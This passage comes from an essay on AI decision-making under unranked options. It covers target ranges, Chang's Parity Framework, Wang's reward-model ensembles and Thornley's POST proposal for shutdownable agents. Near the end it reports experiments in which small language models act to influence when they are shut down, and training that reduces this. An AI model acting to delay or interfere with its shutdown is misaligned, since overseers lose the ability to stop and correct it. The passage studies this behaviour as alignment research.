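Many plans usually meet the target, so designers can make the agent favour the more cautious ones. It could favour actions close to what a person would do, or actions with a low *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world, whether through malfunction or on purpose. Dima and colleagues advise against always picking the safest action by these measures, because that would be another form of extreme optimization. They prefer a random choice in which safer actions are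 more likely.

An upper limit on a measure excludes some of the plans that make a simple threshold dangerous, such as crashing the market to make $1 billion. If a trading system's expected profit must be between $1 million and $1.2 million, and none of its plans lose money, it can give that scheme a probability of at most 0.12%. But if it also has a plan that loses $1 billion, it could choose the scheme about half the time and the losing plan the rest. A fraud that earns $1.1 million also fits the range, and the range doesn't limit hidden harm the way a quantilizer's base distribution does.

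Upper limits are harder to justify when the measures track what is good. A range of 6 to 8.5 for quality and 4 to 10 for numbers allows a guaranteed Small (quality 8, numbers 4) or Large (6 and 10) but excludes Small-plus (9 and 5), which is better than Small. Dima and colleagues avoid this implication by not assuming that more of a measure is always better. If more is better, people should remove the upper limits. With one measure and no upper limit, the agent starts out as a satisficer, but its later targets may gain upper limits as they shrink.

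### Machines that recognize hard choices

Chang's different approach in *Human in the Loop!* is based on her view that options can be on a par. She argues that if machines are to share human values and make choices for people, they should face hard choices too. She thinks the relation between options always permits a coin toss when they are uncertain, incomparable or vague, but never when they are on a par. Sen's rule does not prohibit a coin toss between options that are on a par.

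A system built on Chang's Parity Framework can find that one option is better than, worse than, equal to or on a par with another. When two options are on a par, the system leaves the decision to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes how this might work in recruitment. When the system finds a hard choice between candidates, the hiring committee decides which values matter most in that situation. The committee's answer settles the choice and changes how the system ranks later candidates. Chang's team planned a one-year project with simplified "toy" models and an app to help people with their own hard choices.

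Part of Chang's complaint about existing systems is how engineers set weights. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reports her observation that technologists often assign weights to several criteria, sample the results, and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. This can produce a usable ranking, but it doesn't show that the weights are correct or that a correct set exists.

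### Why weighted sums and Pareto sets miss the difference

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives a more technical argument that current AI agents can't identify unranked options. Systems with several objectives generally use one of two methods. One is a weighted sum, which turns the objectives into a single score, as when self-driving software combines safety, comfort and progress. Any two options then have different scores or the same score, so the system can't represent them as unranked.

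A *Pareto set* contains every option that no other option beats on one objective while at least matching it on the rest. In Wang's example, a consumer chooses between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Both bundles belong to the Pareto set because each has more of one fruit. This holds whether the consumer finds the bundles equally good or can't rank them. A Pareto set could also contain two options that anyone can rank, such as preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect.

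A Pareto set therefore differs from Sen's set of undominated options. Finding a Pareto set means comparing options on each objective separately, whereas an admissible value function combines the objectives in one permissible way, and no permissible combination ranks the cake first.

Wang calls the inability to recognize unranked options the *Identification Problem*. An even spread of probabilities over the options doesn't show that they are unranked, because uncertainty or equally good options would produce the same spread. Language models can describe a choice as hard, but Wang regards this as playing the role of a decision maker rather than weighing objectives of their own. A study reported by Harvard's Ash Center in *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it* found that leading models describe themselves as conflicted over difficult ethical trade-offs and then choose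 decisively. This suggests that a model's description of a choice is a poor predictor of how it will choose. Wang's argument about explicit optimizers doesn't cover the many highly capable agents that now run on language models.

### Three problems for alignment

Wang derives three problems from this limitation. The *blockage problem* arises when people want a system to respect several values that have no exact exchange rate. Even if ethicists all agreed that a range of weights is permissible, a system with one fixed set of weights would still rank options that they consider unranked. More information wouldn't help, because no single set of weights is correct.

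The *untrustworthiness problem* is that people may distrust such a system. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student must choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. We would probably distrust someone who found this choice easy. The objection seems weaker for machines, since people have long relied on software that never treats a choice as hard. Wang accepts this but points out that AI agents often have wider tasks and less supervision than such software.

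The *unreliability problem* affects training. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may already prefer Lisbon, may have come to prefer it by thinking it over, or may have picked arbitrarily. A record of the choice doesn't show which. This is probably the most serious problem for systems that evaluate whole futures, because training on such records could turn many arbitrary picks into what looks like a firm ranking.

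*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes a model that preserves more of this information. It records the evidence for each option separately and calculates both the sum and the difference. The difference is zero whether each option has 0.1 units of evidence in its favour or each has 5. But the sum is 0.2 in the first case, which suggests indifference, and 10 in the second, which suggests conflict. Strong considerations might balance exactly, though, so we would still need the small-improvement test to find out whether the options are unranked.

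A more radical response is to stop basing alignment on preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, criticizes the "preferentist" approach, which includes the idea that people approximately maximize the satisfaction of their preferences. Wang says they would instead align systems with norms for particular roles. Wang worries that choosing these norms would depend more on experts and so be less democratic. Wang also replies that the norms can conflict and leave options unranked as well. That objection doesn't support preference maximization, though, because both approaches would then need a way to deal with unranked options.

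### A jury of reward models

Wang's possible solution is an *ensemble* of reward models with slightly different weights. If all the models favour the same option, the system prefers it. If each model scores two options equally, the system treats the options as equal. If the models disagree, the system labels the choice as hard. Wang takes the idea from Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare a person's permissible preferences to the members of a jury.

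The following example compares this method with the other two. Each option has a score for quality and a score for numbers. The weighted sum counts the two scores equally, while the ensemble has three models, in which quality has 40%, 50% and 60% of the weight respectively.

| Options | Weighted sum | Pareto comparison | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 4) and (4, 8) | Equal | Neither excluded | Hard choice |
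| (8.5, 4) and (4, 8) | First is better | Neither excluded | Hard choice |
| (8, 4) and (0, 4.5) | First is better | Neither excluded | First is better |
| (8, 4) and (8, 4) | Equal | Neither excluded | Equal |

Only the ensemble passes the small-improvement test in the second row and also ranks the easy case in the third. But with two measures and different weights, it rates two options as equal only if their scores are identical. It would treat even a trivial trade-off near the middle of the range as a hard choice, so designers would have to decide which trade-offs are worth flagging.

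Like Sen's rule, the ensemble doesn't protect against errors that all its scales share. Wang has not tested the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model.

### Resolving a hard choice

An agent that recognizes its options are unranked still has to decide what to do. Wang distinguishes *resolving* a hard choice from merely selecting an option. Sartre's student could select one by tossing a coin, but he would resolve the choice only if he deliberated and came to prefer one option. The *Resolution Problem* is that AI agents have no known way to revise their objectives as autonomously as people do. Systems that change their own reward models still follow learning procedures that humans designed.

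It isn't clear that anyone should want to solve this problem. A system that could revise its objectives might adopt dangerous ones, and its decisions would probably be harder to explain. People may also want to keep some trade-offs for themselves. But human input isn't always practical. A self-driving car can't hand control to its passenger at every hard choice, and a random choice may be inappropriate when lives are at stake. Wang suggests that AI systems may need to resolve hard choices themselves if we ever hold them accountable for those choices. When the choice is between whole futures, there is usually time to ask people, so the argument for letting a machine resolve it is much weaker.

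Wang also has several criticisms of Chang and of the philosopher Bryce Goodman, who argued that hard choices set a "hard limit" on decision-making AI:

- They don't make clear which AI systems their conclusions cover. Goodman discusses supervised and reinforcement learning, but he wrote before ChatGPT, and neither he nor Chang deals properly with language models.
- They don't explain why AI must recognize hard choices when ordinary software never had to.
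- Their account of hard choices depends on responding to reasons, which Wang thinks no current AI system does.
- They offer no constructive proposal.

The last criticism no longer applies to Chang, whose team set out to build computational tools. The second is stronger, although a system that plans for a whole civilization differs enough from a spreadsheet to justify higher standards. Wang also rejects Chang's ban on coin tosses in minor cases, such as the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, where a tourist who tosses a coin doesn't seem to have made a mistake.

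### Unranked options as a safety feature

Thornley, who argued that a rational agent can avoid money pumps without complete preferences, wants to give AI systems incomplete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes agents with *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until someone shuts the agent down. The agent prefers better results to worse ones over the same length of time, but has no preference between a shorter trajectory and a longer one, however good either is.

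Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, illustrate this with a grid in which an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown and then collect a coin worth 4. A POST agent presses the button half the time and always takes the best coin it can reach in the time available. They train this behaviour by running the same task repeatedly and paying a reward of

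λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *c* is the value of the coin, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the chosen length, *k* is the number of available lengths, *i* is the number of the current run, and *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one in each of the first four runs. If it takes the best coin in the fifth run, it earns 0.81 for the longer length but about 1.23 for the shorter one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can vary them only by choosing at random.

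An agent that chooses at random between two trajectories may be indifferent between them. But a POST agent should keep choosing at random when one trajectory gets better, as someone with unranked options does in the small-improvement test. Although Wang doubts that behaviour alone can reveal unranked options, this pattern is better evidence of them than a single choice.

Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, POST makes an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each trajectory length is. Such an agent never accepts a worse result to change when shutdown happens. In one test, a model has to write a speech. There is a 60% chance that it is shut down early, which leaves a speech worth 4 points, and a 40% chance that it is shut down later, which leaves a speech worth 9. The model can raise the chance of the later shutdown to 70%, but either speech would then be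 worth one point less. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so an agent that maximizes the expected score would do it. Thornley's agent wouldn't, because the speech would be worse whenever shutdown happened.

The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 500 such prompts. Training used only choices without chance, so these prompts tested whether the behaviour carried over.

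| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing shutdown was most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, then 30% after training | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama | 42%, then 23% after training | 53%, then 0% |

This is a large effect, but a 23% or 30% chance of interfering with shutdown would be far too high in a powerful system. Control tests also showed that Llama had learned to avoid influencing shutdown too broadly, since it did so even when influencing shutdown would have improved the result at every length. The researchers still have to test the method on more complex agents and tasks.

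In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions of this kind reduce performance too much, and that existing evidence doesn't show that AI systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. Cullen and colleagues found that their grid-world agents were 11% to 18% more useful than conventional ones on new tasks, but their measure compares an agent only with what it could have achieved in a trajectory of the same length. In the example with two coins, a perfect POST agent gets the highest possible usefulness score even though it collects 3 on average and an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4. In the speech test, neutrality lowers the score by half a point.

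*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also approaches shutdown through the structure of preferences. It treats each act as a task combined with an instruction to shut down or not, and requires preferences about the task and preferences about the instruction to be independent of each other.

Thornley leaves a gap in the agent's preferences to remove a reason for it to resist people's decisions, whereas Chang and Wang try to copy a gap in human values. Thornley's agent should have no preference between a longer trajectory and a shorter one, even if people are certain that the longer one is better.

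### What the designs do with two unranked futures

The designs differ most clearly when the choice is between Small-plus and Large, which are unranked, or between Small and Small-plus, where Small-plus is better.

| Design | Small-plus or Large | Small or Small-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Target range | Either, or a random mixture, if the expected scores are in range | May choose Small if it is in range |
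| Ensemble | Flags a hard choice, then asks people or picks at random | Small-plus |
| Parity Framework | Asks people | Small-plus |
| POST agent | Picks at random if the futures involve different trajectory lengths, and otherwise follows its preferences | The one it prefers, if the lengths are the same |

People might reasonably object to a machine choosing between two long-term futures at random, even if Sen's rule permits it. Asking them respects their authority and keeps both futures open until they answer. But waiting for an answer can be worse on some scales, so designers have to compare asking with the other options.

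None of the designs automatically keeps both futures open for longer. An agent with a target range can shrink its targets slowly, which leaves more acceptable plans for later steps. Favouring actions with a low disordering potential may instead limit how many different histories the agent could bring about. That limit is compatible with viatopia if people can still change course themselves, but not if they depend on the agent to do it.

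### Who decides what is good enough

A target range still adds up different values if its boundaries are defined by their total. The fruit buyer's target requires ten items in total, so it sets an exchange rate of one apple for one orange. A target of at least 10 points of quality and numbers combined would bring back a single scale in the same way.

Separate minimums for quality and numbers don't require an exchange rate between the two, but they can still settle a choice between unranked futures. Minimums of 6 for both leave only Large, while minimums of 8 for quality and 5 for numbers leave only Small-plus. By setting the minimums, an agent's designers can choose between these futures without saying which is better, and the agent might then appear to have met a neutral standard.

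Choosing the weights for an ensemble raises the same problem. If the weight on quality ranges from 40% to 60% across its models, (8, 4) and (4, 8) are unranked. If it ranges from 55% to 60%, (8, 4) is better. Neither design needs a complete ranking of futures, but each needs someone with the authority to set a boundary. A developer might reasonably do this for a shopping agent. For a system that affects whole futures, the people who would live with the result have a much stronger claim to take part in the decision, though many of them don't exist yet.
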